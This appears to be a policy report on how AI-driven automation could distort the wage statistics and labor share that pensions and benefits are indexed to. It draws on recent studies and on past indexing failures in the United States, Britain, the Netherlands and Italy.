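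A shift from payroll jobs to freelance work would be a problem for several indexes at once. A programmer who can't find a job and takes occasional freelance work counts as employed, however little the work pays. But average wages calculated from payrolls leave that programmer out, and how much of their income counts toward the labor share depends on a statistical assumption.

Researchers outside the United States have also found less hiring of the young and little change in total employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that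 used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. These results closely resemble the American ones, although they are sometimes grouped with studies that find no effect.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Palagashvili notes that in the United States, employment outcomes have also weakened among young people with relatively little exposure to AI, so economy-wide factors may explain part of the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in 2025 that Humlum and Vestergaard had found minimal effects on entry-level earnings and hours in Denmark.

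The French Treasury (DG Trésor) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. That seems right for the total effect. It also means the main indexes' stability is weak evidence about how they would behave if machines could do most work.

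### Why pay can rise as jobs disappear

Automation can also move pay and employment in opposite directions within an occupation. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains this by which tasks machines take over. In its model, every worker in an occupation must be able to do every task that machines don't. Some of these tasks require training, so people without it can't enter the occupation.

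If machines take over the simpler tasks in a job, the remaining work requires more expertise on average. Each worker can spend more time on that work and produces more, but fewer people are qualified to do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If machines take over the expert tasks, people with less training can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices but kept the counting, stocking and weighing. The table gives the estimates for both, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports the same changes in percentages.

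| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Change | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Multiplying the number of workers by hourly pay roughly estimates total wages, if hours per worker stayed the same. By this estimate, total wages fell by about 5 percent for accounting clerks although their hourly pay rose by 39 percent, and more than doubled for inventory clerks although their hourly pay fell. A benefit tied to average pay in either occupation would have moved in the opposite direction from the wages available to fund it.

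Autor and Thompson examined how changes in an occupation's tasks relate to its pay and employment, using data on 303 occupations. They estimated the expertise each task requires from the wording of official job descriptions, on the theory that specialized tasks involve rarer words that mostly appear in one field. Occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones tended to have rising pay and falling employment, relative to the rest of the economy. Pay tended to fall and employment to rise, again in relative terms, in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones.

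The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because employers needed fewer of them as each became more productive.

Some of the rise in accounting clerks' pay is probably a composition effect. The model predicts that less qualified people will leave the occupation or never enter it, so average pay can rise by more than any individual's pay. The model could also help explain why AI has had so little effect on wages so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be raising pay in some jobs and lowering it in others, and that these effects roughly cancel out.

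The pattern describes partial automation, in which people still have tasks to do. Restrepo's model implies that the wage for a skill falls when machines take over its last task. The average wage could therefore rise for years as machines took over simple tasks, then fall when they took over expert ones.

### Which indexes move first

So far, hiring of young people in exposed occupations has changed first, followed by their employment. Neither measure is among the five standard indexes. Total employment and base pay have changed much less. This order could change if an AI system suddenly replaced experienced workers, which could cause mass layoffs and would then raise unemployment within months.

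The early signal would be difficult to use in a transfer formula. The Stanford researchers update their ADP results every month, but the records belong to a private company that handles payroll for one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, 2026). The method is also still changing. After the team improved its data processing, the simple comparisons stayed similar, but the estimates that control for changes at each firm became more sensitive to technical choices. That sensitivity is manageable in research, but a government would have trouble defending a payment that depended on such estimates.

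Of the five standard indexes, unemployment is probably the first to respond to layoffs, while participation falls when people give up looking for work. Average and median wages are the most likely to move the wrong way, because they rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs. Unemployment can also move the wrong way, falling when discouraged people stop searching. The labor share best detects a shift of income from workers to owners of capital, but it is published late, is revised for years and can rise in a recession.

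## Wage-indexed benefits when labor's share of income falls

A country that ties its benefits to wages also ties them, less visibly, to the labor share. The simplified pension used earlier to test solvency costs *b* × *w* × *N*, a fraction *b* of the average wage *w* for each of *N* pensioners. With *L* workers and an output of *Y*, the labor share is *w* × *L* ÷ *Y*, so dividing the cost by output gives:

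benefits as a share of output = *b* × (*N* ÷ *L*) × labor share

If *b*, the number of recipients and the number of workers stay the same, benefits as a share of output move in proportion to the labor share. When the labor share falls by a tenth, from 60 to 54 percent, benefits' share of output also falls by a tenth. This holds whether wages are rising or falling, because only their growth relative to output matters.

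In the United States, the labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to government data that Autor and Kausik cite. If the ratio of recipients to workers had stayed constant, a benefit fully indexed to wages would have lost about 14 percent of its share of output over that period, even though average real wages grew.

Official pension projections assume that this decline is over. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) assumes that the ratio of workers' compensation to GDP will change by 0.00 percent a year in the long run. It projects that productivity will grow by 1.63 percent a year and average real earnings by 1.15 percent. If compensation instead fell by 1 percent a year relative to GDP, real earnings and new pensions would both grow by only about 0.15 percent a year.

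### An estimate for Europe

Bastani and colleagues estimate how much automation would change benefit spending in the European Union. Their model has a market sector and a public sector, which provides services such as health care and education. As in Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do tasks below a threshold that rises as AI improves.

In the model, machines are cheaper than workers, so firms use machines for every task that machines can do. Each task accounts for the same share of a sector's costs, so the sector's labor share equals the share of its tasks that people do. If firms automate another 5 percent of all tasks, the labor share falls by 5 percentage points.

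The researchers set the model's starting point with data for the 27 EU countries in 2023:

| | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Labor share, market sector | 46.1% |
| Labor share, public services | 77.6% |
| Public services as a share of value added | 18.3% |
| Labor share, whole economy | 51.9% |
| Tax rate on labor income | 37.0% |
| Tax rate on capital income | 19.6% |
| Cost saving when a machine replaces a worker | 20% |

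Value added is an economy's output minus the materials and services that firms buy from each other, and it is close to GDP. The 20 percent cost saving is an assumption based on experiments in which AI helped workers, and savings could differ when AI replaces workers.

In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and another 2.5 percent in public services. The overall labor share falls by about 4.5 percentage points, to 47.4 percent. This drop is far smaller than in the three test cases and close to the roughly 5-point fall in the labor share of companies worldwide between 1975 and 2012. Real value added grows by 12 percent, wages by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent.

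Cash benefits, such as pensions and unemployment insurance, start at 17.6 percent of value added. If they all follow wages, they grow by 2.8 percent, while value added grows by 12.6 percent when measured in the same units:

17.6% × 1.028 ÷ 1.126 ≈ 16.1%

Benefits' share of value added therefore falls by about 1.5 percentage points. If benefits follow consumer prices instead, they don't grow in real terms, and their share falls by about 2.0 percentage points, to 15.6 percent.

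These savings are large compared with the damage automation does to the rest of the budget. If public services grow as much as people want them to, and benefits keep pace with value added, the deficit rises by 0.87 percent of value added, mostly because of lost tax revenue. When one euro of income shifts from workers to owners of capital, the government loses about 17 cents of tax, because it taxes capital income at a lower rate. But it pays out 34 cents in cash benefits for every euro of labor income (17.6 ÷ 51.9), so if benefits follow wages, the same shift saves it 34 cents. The deficit then falls by about 0.7 percent of value added.

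### Why the supply of capital matters

The 2.8 percent wage increase depends on the assumption that firms can rent as many machines as they want at a fixed world price. When machines can do more tasks, production gets cheaper and firms want to expand. They rent more machines at the same price, which increases the capital stock by 23 percent, but the number of workers is fixed, so firms bid up wages until the cost saving is gone.

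Bastani and colleagues also consider the opposite assumption, that the number of machines can't grow. Firms then compete for the existing machines, and the yearly cost of renting one rises from about 16 percent of its value to about 17 percent. A machine that used to be 20 percent cheaper than a worker is now only 3 or 4 percent cheaper. Workers who have lost tasks to machines compete for the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down by 9 to 10 percent. Output barely changes.

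The next table shows both versions under three indexing rules, assuming public services follow demand. The benefit figures for fixed capital come from applying the same arithmetic to the study's wage and value-added figures.

| Benefits follow | Plentiful capital: change in benefit | Plentiful capital: share of value added | Fixed capital: change in benefit | Fixed capital: share of value added |
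|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | +12.6% | 17.6% | −0.5% | 17.6% |
| Wages | +2.8% | 16.1% | −9.4% | 16.0% |
| Prices | 0% | 15.6% | 0% | 17.7% |

Wage-indexed benefits end up at about 16 percent of value added whether or not the economy grows, because the labor share falls by almost the same amount in both cases. Recipients get a small raise if the economy grows and a cut of more than 9 percent if it doesn't. Price indexing protects them from that cut, but it saves the government money only if the economy grows.

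The researchers suggest treating the case with fixed capital as the short run and the case with plentiful capital as the long run, although their model doesn't describe how an economy moves from one to the other. Wage-indexed benefits could therefore fall for some years before rising, as wages do in Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario.

The model also assumes full employment. Workers in it whose tasks go to machines always find other work at the going wage, so automation can't increase the number of people who need benefits or reduce the number who pay taxes. Bastani and colleagues think automation may well reduce employment, and that their results therefore probably understate the pressure on budgets.

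The model also has only one kind of worker. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) uses a model with three. In that model, pay falls for workers whom AI can replace, such as customer-service staff. It grows in line with GDP for workers AI doesn't replace, such as nurses, and faster than GDP for those who help build AI.

When AI companies compete in that model, all income goes to workers, so the average wage grows as fast as output. A pension tied to the average wage would keep its share of output even while some workers' pay fell. But because the model has no separate capital income, it is more useful for showing how wages can diverge than for predicting how labor's share of income will change.

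### Paying for benefits with a tax on wages

So far, the question has been how much benefits cost relative to the economy, not how a program pays for them. Many public pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning that this year's payroll taxes pay for this year's benefits. The solvency condition introduced earlier then applies:

benefit × recipients = payroll tax rate × wage × workers

Suppose the test economy has 30 pensioners, who each receive half the average wage, and a payroll tax of 25 percent. At the start, pensions cost 0.5 × 30 = 15, and the tax also raises 15 (25 percent of 60). The table shows the results after automation doubles output. The last row compares a pension with output per person, counting the 60 original workers and the 30 pensioners.

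| | Start | Case 1: fewer jobs, higher pay | Case 2: same jobs and pay | Case 3: same jobs, half the pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension per person | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cost of pensions | 15 | 22.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Payroll tax revenue | 15 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pensions as a share of output | 15% | 11.25% | 7.5% | 3.75% |
| Pension relative to output per person | 45% | 34% | 22.5% | 11% |

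In Case 1, the program becomes insolvent. Pensions rise by half because the remaining workers' pay does, but total wages are still 60, so the tax raises no more than before. To close the gap, the government would have to raise the payroll tax to 37.5 percent or cut pensions by a third. The 20 people without jobs would also need support. Paying them half their old wage would cost another 10 and bring the required tax to 54 percent.

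The country could easily afford to cover the pension shortfall, which is less than 4 percent of output. Capital income has grown by 100, but a payroll tax doesn't apply to it.

In Cases 2 and 3, the program's budget balances, so a government that looked only at its accounts would see no problem, but pensions shrink as a share of output. Case 2 is what Restrepo's wage formula implies when machine compute grows and nothing else changes. Pensioners can buy as much as before, but pensions fall from 15 to 7.5 percent of output. In Case 3, pensioners lose half their income while output doubles.

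Under wage indexing, the program therefore runs short of money if automation takes jobs, and pensions become inadequate if automation holds down pay. A price-indexed pension would stay at 0.5 and cost 15 in all three cases, so the program would balance in Cases 1 and 2 but fall short by 7.5 in Case 3.

In American Social Security, only the starting pension follows wages, so the timing of the deficit would depend on the case. In Case 1, existing retirees would still receive 0.5 each, so the program would balance at first, then run a growing shortfall as new retirees started at 0.75. In Case 3, existing pensions would still cost 15 while revenue fell to 7.5, so the shortfall would appear at once, then shrink as new retirees with smaller pensions replaced earlier ones.

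### Where the American program starts from

The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026) puts Social Security's non-interest income at 12.91 percent of taxable payroll in 2026. *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (Munnell, 2026), which uses the same projections, puts the program's cost at 15.4 percent, rising to about 20.5 percent by 2085, mainly because the number of workers per retiree is falling. Aging therefore strains the program in the same way as the job losses in Case 1.

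Wages subject to Social Security tax have also grown more slowly than the wages in the index used to set benefits. About 90 percent of covered earnings were below the taxable limit in 1983 and about 83 percent in 2020, according to *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. At a given tax rate, this decline reduces revenue by about 8 percent relative to total earnings. The simple balance between benefits and revenue holds only if the index and the tax cover the same pay.

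Employers also pay workers partly in health insurance, which isn't subject to the payroll tax. Social Security's cost keeps rising relative to taxable payroll but more or less stabilizes relative to GDP, going from 5.3 to about 6.8 percent. Munnell attributes this difference to the growth of health benefits. The program can thus lose part of its tax base even if the labor share, which includes these benefits, doesn't change.

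Automation can also change the number of recipients, but does not always raise that number. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) found that exposure to industrial robots reduced applications for disability benefits in American local labor markets. The evidence comes mostly from car manufacturing, so it is weak evidence about AI in offices.

### How far the labor tax base could shrink

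To keep pensions at their original 15 percent of output using a payroll tax, a government would have to set the rate at 15 percent divided by the labor share. That rate is 25 percent at the start and 50 percent in Cases 1 and 2. In Case 3 it is 100 percent, because total wages are only 15 percent of output.

The real limit is lower, because people work less when taxes take more of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labor can raise:

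maximum revenue as a share of output = *s* ÷ (1 + *ε* × *s*)

Here *s* is the labor share, and *ε* measures how strongly people's work responds to their after-tax pay. The formula holds the capital stock and the consumption tax constant. If *ε* is 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the results are:

| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
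| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 15% | 93% | 14% |

If labor's share of income were 15 percent, no wage tax could pay for pensions worth 15 percent of output, even if all the revenue went to pensions. The most a wage tax could raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as the labor share does.

This limit is relative to output. Korinek and Lockwood point out that labor earnings could still rise in absolute terms if AI makes the economy much larger. A smaller tax base need not cause a deficit in a program whose benefits follow wages, as Cases 2 and 3 show. A smaller base is a much bigger problem for spending that grows with the economy, such as public services, and for any attempt to keep pensions from falling behind output.

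Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue, because people pay them whether their money comes from work or wealth. They estimate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. This tax base could shrink if AI systems used a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. But in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a levy on AI raises roughly 5 to 25 percent less revenue once AI suppliers respond to it.

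*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the labor tax base would seriously erode only if labor's share of income fell dramatically and persistently. It considers such a fall highly unlikely because workers who lose their jobs to AI are unlikely to leave the labor market for good.

This is a good argument against Case 1 but a weaker one against Cases 2 and 3, where everyone has a job and the labor share still falls by half or more. The American labor share also fell by more than 9 percentage points between 1987 and 2019 without mass unemployment. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2025) presents a model in which automation, unlike ordinary technical progress, always lowers the labor share in the long run.

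*Automation and Taxation* (2021), a study of European countries, calls it controversial whether automation undermines governments' ability to raise taxes. Firms that use robots still pay taxes on their profits, their sales and the wages of their remaining workers. That is more reassuring for a government's total revenue than for a pension program funded only by a tax on wages.

### Whether a falling benefit share is a relief

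A finance ministry may welcome a fall in benefits relative to output. In every automation scenario that Bastani and colleagues tested for the EU as a whole, indexing benefits to wages or prices saved governments more than they lost on the rest of the budget. In the benchmark scenario with plentiful capital, a government could raise pensions by 2.8 percent in real terms, let health care and education grow with demand, and still reduce its deficit without raising tax rates.

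Recipients keep their buying power in that scenario, but the savings still come at their expense, because their payments would be almost 10 percent higher if benefits had kept pace with value added. The difference would be much larger in the test cases.

The relief could also easily disappear. In the benchmark scenario, wage indexing saves a net 0.7 percent or so of value added, while benefits cost about 16 percent. If automation increased the number of recipients by just over 4 percent, at the same average benefit, the added spending would cancel the saving, even before counting the taxes those people no longer paid. The estimate also overstates what governments save by holding benefits down, because it ignores the part of each benefit they recover through income tax.

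The result also depends on who owns the machines. The baseline model assumes that all capital income goes to domestic residents, but Europe may buy much of its AI from companies elsewhere. If foreign investors financed all the additional capital and paid tax only in their own countries, the deficit would rise by 2.9 percent of value added before any savings on benefits. Neither wage nor price indexing would save that much. If European governments could tax the income where the machines operate, the deficit would rise by at most 0.8 percent of value added, and either indexing rule would save more than that.

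## How indexed benefits have gone wrong in the past

Governments have indexed payments for decades, and several of their formulas went wrong long before AI was a concern. The mistakes had different causes, and automation would bring back only some of them.

### The American formula that counted inflation twice

Until 1972, Congress passed a new law each time it wanted to raise Social Security benefits. The Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund Part II* (2023) points out that this kept costs down, because benefits stayed fixed between votes while wages grew. In 1972 Congress made the increases automatic and tied them to consumer prices.

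A pension was then a percentage of a worker's average past earnings, and the law raised the percentage whenever prices rose. This worked for people who had already retired, but the same percentages applied to people still at work, whose wages were also rising with inflation. Suppose the percentage is 40 and average earnings are $500 a month, which gives a pension of $200. If prices and earnings both rise by 10 percent, an existing retiree's pension rises to $220, but a new retiree gets 44 percent of $550, or $242, which is 21 percent more than before.

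Another feature of the formula partly hid the problem. It paid a high percentage of the first dollars of monthly earnings and lower percentages of the rest, and the dollar limits of these brackets didn't rise with inflation. As wages grew, more of each worker's pay counted at the lower percentages, which held pensions down. The table shows how the two effects combine in a simplified formula that pays 100 percent of the first $100 and 30 percent of anything above it. The table assumes that a worker's average earnings grow as fast as wages. In practice they lagged, because the average included earlier years.

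| | Average monthly earnings | Pension | Pension as a share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | $220 | 44% |
| After ten years of 2% inflation and 4% wage growth | $740 | $356 | 48% |
| After ten years of 8% inflation and 8% wage growth | $1,079 | $850 | 79% |

The 1970s were closer to the last row. According to Little Known Facts' *It's Fine to Embrace FDR's Vision of Social Security*, inflation was high and real wages fell between 1973 and 1982. Inflation made the formula's error expensive, but the formula was wrong from the start. Even under the economic assumptions of 1972, it would have raised pensions relative to earnings, slightly for middle earners and a lot for low earners.

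In 1977 Congress separated the two groups, a change known as "decoupling", and created today's formula, in which the percentages for new pensions stay fixed. *The Unresolved OASDI Decoupling Issue*, an actuarial paper from that year, compares two rival proposals that would both have ended the double counting. One indexed past earnings to wages. The other, from a panel led by the economist William Hsiao, indexed them to prices, so pensions would have fallen relative to wages as the economy grew. Congress chose wage indexing, which is why American pensions now depend so heavily on the average wage.

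The correction stopped pensions from rising further relative to earnings but didn't return them to their earlier level. Conversable Economist's *When Social Security Went Haywire in the 1970s* (2026) quotes the pension researcher Andrew Biggs, who calculates that the average new retiree in 2026 would receive about 25 percent less if pensions had kept their 1969 ratio to earnings. Biggs thinks keeping that ratio would almost certainly have prevented the funding crises of 1977 and 1983 and the one expected in 2032. But his estimate overstates the cost of the indexing error because it includes increases that Congress voted for deliberately.

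The correction also caused a long political dispute. People born just after 1916 could get noticeably smaller pensions than people a few days older with almost the same earnings, a gap known as the "notch". The Social Security Administration's *The Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue* reports that a commission later examined their complaint and found no evidence that Congress had singled them out. Their pensions replaced the same share of earnings as those of later retirees, and the slightly older group had done unusually well. Even so, a government that corrects an overgenerous formula should expect the first people affected to feel cheated.

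### A ceiling that followed the wrong average

The ceiling on earnings subject to Social Security tax has risen at the same rate as average wages since 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service. High earnings have grown faster than average earnings, so the taxed share of pay has fallen.

The rule has kept the share of workers who earn less than the ceiling stable at roughly 94 percent. But the program's revenue depends on the share of pay below the ceiling, which fell from 90 percent in 1983 to about 86 percent in 2010 (Social Security Administration, 2011) and 81.4 percent in 2021 (Economic Policy Institute, *A record share of earnings was not subject to Social Security taxes*).

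A small example shows why indexing the ceiling to the average didn't prevent this. Suppose 94 workers earn 50 each, 6 earn 200 each, and the ceiling is 130. Average pay is 59, and so 93 percent of pay is taxable. Pay for the 6 workers then doubles to 400, and nobody else gets a raise.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage | 59 | 71 | +20% |
| Ceiling | 130 | 156 | +20% |
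| Total pay | 5,900 | 7,100 | +20% |
| Taxable pay | 5,480 | 5,639 | +3% |
| Taxable share of pay | 93% | 79% | −14 points |

New pensions would eventually rise by 20 percent as well, because their formula uses the same average wage. The program would then be committed to paying everyone 20 percent more with only 3 percent more revenue.

The Economic Policy Institute estimates that each percentage point of earnings above the ceiling cost the program $12.6 billion in 2021. At that rate, the fall in the share of earnings below the ceiling from 90 to 81.4 percent cost about $108 billion that year. The net loss is smaller over workers' lifetimes, because earnings above the ceiling don't count toward pensions either.

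The 90 percent standard is debatable. The Social Security Administration puts the long-run average at about 83 percent, so the share in 1983 was unusually high. But Congress knew that share when it overhauled the program's finances that year. The decline since then has been hard to predict. AARP Public Policy Institute's *How Does Earnings Inequality Affect Social Security Financing* cites an official projection that the share would fall to 82.2 percent in 2022 and then settle at 82.5 percent, but it was already lower than that in 2021.

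Congress hasn't changed the indexing rule. CBS News' *Growing U.S. inequality is worsening Social Security's financial crunch, group says* describes several proposals. The Social Security Administration estimates that removing or phasing out the ceiling would close between 22 and 67 percent of the program's funding gap. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, suggests raising the ceiling automatically whenever the taxable share of pay, which is what matters for revenue, drops below 87 percent.

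### The British triple lock

When the British government announced the triple lock in 2010, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official fiscal forecaster, expected it to cost little more than a plain link to earnings. The OBR forecast an extra cost of £0.5 billion a year by 2014–15 and expected the pension to outpace earnings by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year in the long run.

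That forecast assumed that earnings would usually grow faster than prices and by more than 2.5 percent. Instead, earnings grew slowly and inflation was volatile. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025) reports that prices or the 2.5 percent minimum set the increase in eight of the first 13 years. It estimates that the lock will add £15.5 billion a year to pension spending by 2029–30, compared with £5.2 billion under the original assumptions.

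Volatile earnings growth alone can raise the cost of the pension. Suppose prices rise by 3 percent every year, while earnings rise by 1 percent one year and 5 percent the next. Earnings and prices both grow by about 3 percent a year on average, but the pension rises by the higher figure each year, 3 percent and then 5, for an average of 4. If earnings had grown by a steady 3 percent, the pension would also have risen by 3 percent a year.

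Long-run projections therefore depend heavily on which past decades the OBR uses as a guide. If earnings and inflation behave as they did from the early 1990s to 2009–10, the lock raises pensions 0.11 percentage points a year faster than earnings, and state pensions cost 6.3 percent of GDP by the early 2070s. If they behave as they have since 2010–11, the gap is 0.93 points and pensions cost 9.1 percent. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects in its baseline that spending will rise from 5 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to about 9 percent in 2075–76, or to about 7 percent if pensions follow earnings alone. The OBR made these projections before the government decided to change the lock.

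#### The 8.3 percent year

The pandemic caused a more sudden problem. In 2020 average earnings fell by 1 percent, and the government passed a law so it could still raise pensions by 2.5 percent. A year later, earnings were up 8.3 percent. The official notes to the *Social Security (Up-Rating Of Benefits) Act 2021* attribute this rise to the previous year's fall in earnings and to unusual movements in and out of work during the pandemic. The work and pensions secretary called it a "statistical anomaly", according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security (Up-rating of Benefits) Bill*.

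The Act suspended the earnings link for one year, so pensions rose by 3.1 percent, in line with prices. The OBR's *Overview of the October 2021 Economic and fiscal outlook* (2021) estimated that this would save £6.7 billion a year by 2026–27.

One version of the bill published by the UK Parliament would have kept the earnings link but adjusted the 8.3 percent figure for the effects of the pandemic. This would have been a more precise correction, but someone would have had to decide how much of the figure was due to the pandemic.

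The next table compares the two-year results under different rules. The last row uses the rule planned for 2030, which keeps the yearly minimum but otherwise targets the pension's level relative to earnings. This calculation assumes the pension was at its target level before the pandemic.

| | First year | Second year | Two years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | −1.0% | +8.3% | +7.2% |
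| Pension under the full triple lock | +2.5% | +8.3% | +11.0% |
| Pension with the link suspended | +2.5% | +3.1% | +5.7% |
| Pension under the rule planned for 2030 | +2.5% | +4.6% | +7.2% |

The full lock would have given pensioners almost 4 percentage points more than workers, because pensions would not have fallen with earnings but would have risen with the recovery. The suspension overcorrected and left pensions behind earnings over the two years. The planned rule would have matched earnings without any emergency law, because it compares levels, so a fall that later reverses doesn't affect it.

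The chancellor confirmed the changes to the triple lock in the October 2026 Budget, according to Actuarial Post's *Pensions in the Budget 2026*. They resemble the Australian system that the Institute for Fiscal Studies recommends, in which pensions follow earnings in the long run but get temporary protection when prices rise faster.

### The Dutch link and its escape clause

In November 1991 the Dutch senate passed a law that ties the minimum wage and social benefits to average growth in contract wages, the pay rates in collective agreements. The law allows the government to depart from this link only under certain conditions, as *De A van de WKA* (1991) explains.

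The government planned to judge those conditions mainly by the number of benefit recipients per worker, which was 0.86 in 1990. If forecasters expected this ratio to rise, the government could raise benefits more slowly than wages rose. The ratio is a sensible measure because solvency in the simple pension model used earlier depends on it and not on the wage. With benefits at half the average wage, a ratio of 0.86 requires a payroll tax of 43 percent, and a ratio of 1 requires 50 percent.

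The exception quickly became routine. The government already wanted to depart from the link for 1992, and *De A van de WKA* notes that people could easily disagree about whether the conditions were met. A few years later, members of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, complained that the link had never applied in full since the law took effect. By then the government had announced that benefits would get only half the normal increase in 1996, 1997 and 1998. The ratio was supposed to limit the government's discretion, but it apparently did little to stop the government from breaking its promise.

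Members also disputed the ratio. One cited advice that sick civil servants and former civil servants on redundancy pay made the ratio look too low, while part-time workers who had become unemployed or fully disabled made it look too high.

Even a full link to contract wages would have let benefits fall behind actual pay. Contract wages exclude promotions, bonuses and other individual raises, which added an average of about 1 percent a year to Dutch pay between 1970 and 2009. If contract wages grow by 3 percent a year and actual pay by 4 percent, benefits linked to contract wages lose about a third of their value relative to actual pay over 40 years.

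The Dutch law protects solvency by allowing benefits to become less adequate. When many people lose their jobs, the ratio worsens and benefits can fall behind wages just as more people start to depend on them. That may be unavoidable if workers' wages are the only source of funding, but it is harsh when the country as a whole is getting richer.

### Italy's wage escalator

Italy's *scala mobile*, or "escalator", indexed wages to consumer prices. Although it wasn't a transfer, it is the best-known example of an indexing rule that changed the number it followed. *The "Single point" Wage Indexation and Inflation Control* (Sandonà 2026) studies the debate over the version that unions and employers agreed on in 1975, which gave all workers the same amount of money for each point the price index rose. A raise of 10 is 10 percent for someone who earns 100 but 5 percent for someone who earns 200,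 so inflation also narrowed relative differences in pay.

The arrangement protected workers from price increases, but it also passed those increases on to employers, who could raise prices again. If firms pass on all their costs and the central bank doesn't intervene, the final increase in prices is:

total price rise = initial rise ÷ (1 − wage share of costs × share of inflation that wages recover)

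If wages make up 60 percent of costs and are fully indexed to prices, an initial price rise of 10 percent grows to 25 percent (10 ÷ 0.4). If wages recover only half of inflation, the total rise is about 14 percent.

The oil shock of 1973–74 put the system under this kind of pressure. *Italy* (Giavazzi and Spaventa, 1989) finds that the prices of manufactured goods rose by 17.2 percent a year in 1975–76, with labor costs accounting for 16.7 percentage points of the increase. Consumer price inflation reached 25 percent in the autumn of 1980. Indexation was only partly responsible, because unions also won large raises on top of it, and monetary policy was loose for much of the period.

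The two economists are less critical of the outcome than most. Wages were indexed but income tax brackets were not, so inflation pushed workers into higher brackets, raising the tax burden on industrial workers by almost 9 percentage points between 1974 and 1980. The extra revenue helped the government cut employers' social security contributions from 39.3 to 29.7 percent of gross wages between 1976 and 1980, which restored profits and investment. Italy then brought inflation down with a cumulative loss of output relative to trend of 5.6 percent, compared with 11.7 percent in Britain.

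This is a good reason not to blame indexation for every Italian problem of the period. But it also means the formula protected workers much less than it appeared to, because taxes took part of their wage gains. Unions took years to notice the full effect.

Italy took most of a decade to dismantle its wage escalator. According to Maccarrone's *Inflation and collective bargaining in Italy* (2023), a government decree in February 1984 canceled four points of indexation and split the trade unions, and the Communist Party failed to overturn it in a referendum the following year. By then the escalator had almost stopped narrowing pay differences. Italy abolished it in 1992, during a financial crisis, and the government, unions and employers replaced it with a new bargaining system in 1993, according to *Assessing the Impact of Incomes Policy* (2010).

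### Which failures automation would bring back

The failures had four main causes: a wrong formula, a change in the distribution of pay, a distorted statistic and feedback from the payment to the index. In the Dutch case, solvency also conflicted with adequacy, and no formula fully removes that conflict.

A change in the distribution of pay seems the most likely problem to recur, because it doesn't require mass unemployment or even a fall in the average wage. In the earlier example, automation cuts the pay of 40 workers from 1 to 0.5 and raises the pay of the other 20 to 2. The average wage stays at 1, so the ceiling on taxable pay stays at 1.5. But taxable pay falls from 60 to 50, and a 25 percent payroll tax raises 12.5 instead of 15, while pensions still cost 15. The American program has had a mild version of this problem for 40 years.

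Automation could also cause problems for formulas that work only while wages grow. The 1972 formula needed healthy wage growth to offset its double counting, and the triple lock has a similar weakness. Suppose the economy takes ten years to reach Case 3, in which output doubles and wages halve, while prices stay the same. The 2.5 percent minimum would raise the pension from 0.5 to 0.64, while the average wage would fall to 0.5. Pensions would cost 19.2, but a 25 percent payroll tax would raise only 7.5. The country could afford the pensions, since they would fall from 15 to 9.6 percent of output, but it couldn't pay for them with a tax on wages. The rule planned for 2030 has the same minimum and would give the same result.

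Under automation, earnings figures would probably stay distorted for longer than they did in 2021. The British government could suspend its earnings link for a year because it expected the labor market to return to normal. If automation permanently removes low-paid jobs, the composition effect raises the average wage, which does not later fall back. A rule that targets the pension's level relative to earnings deals well with a temporary spike, but it would preserve the error in this case.

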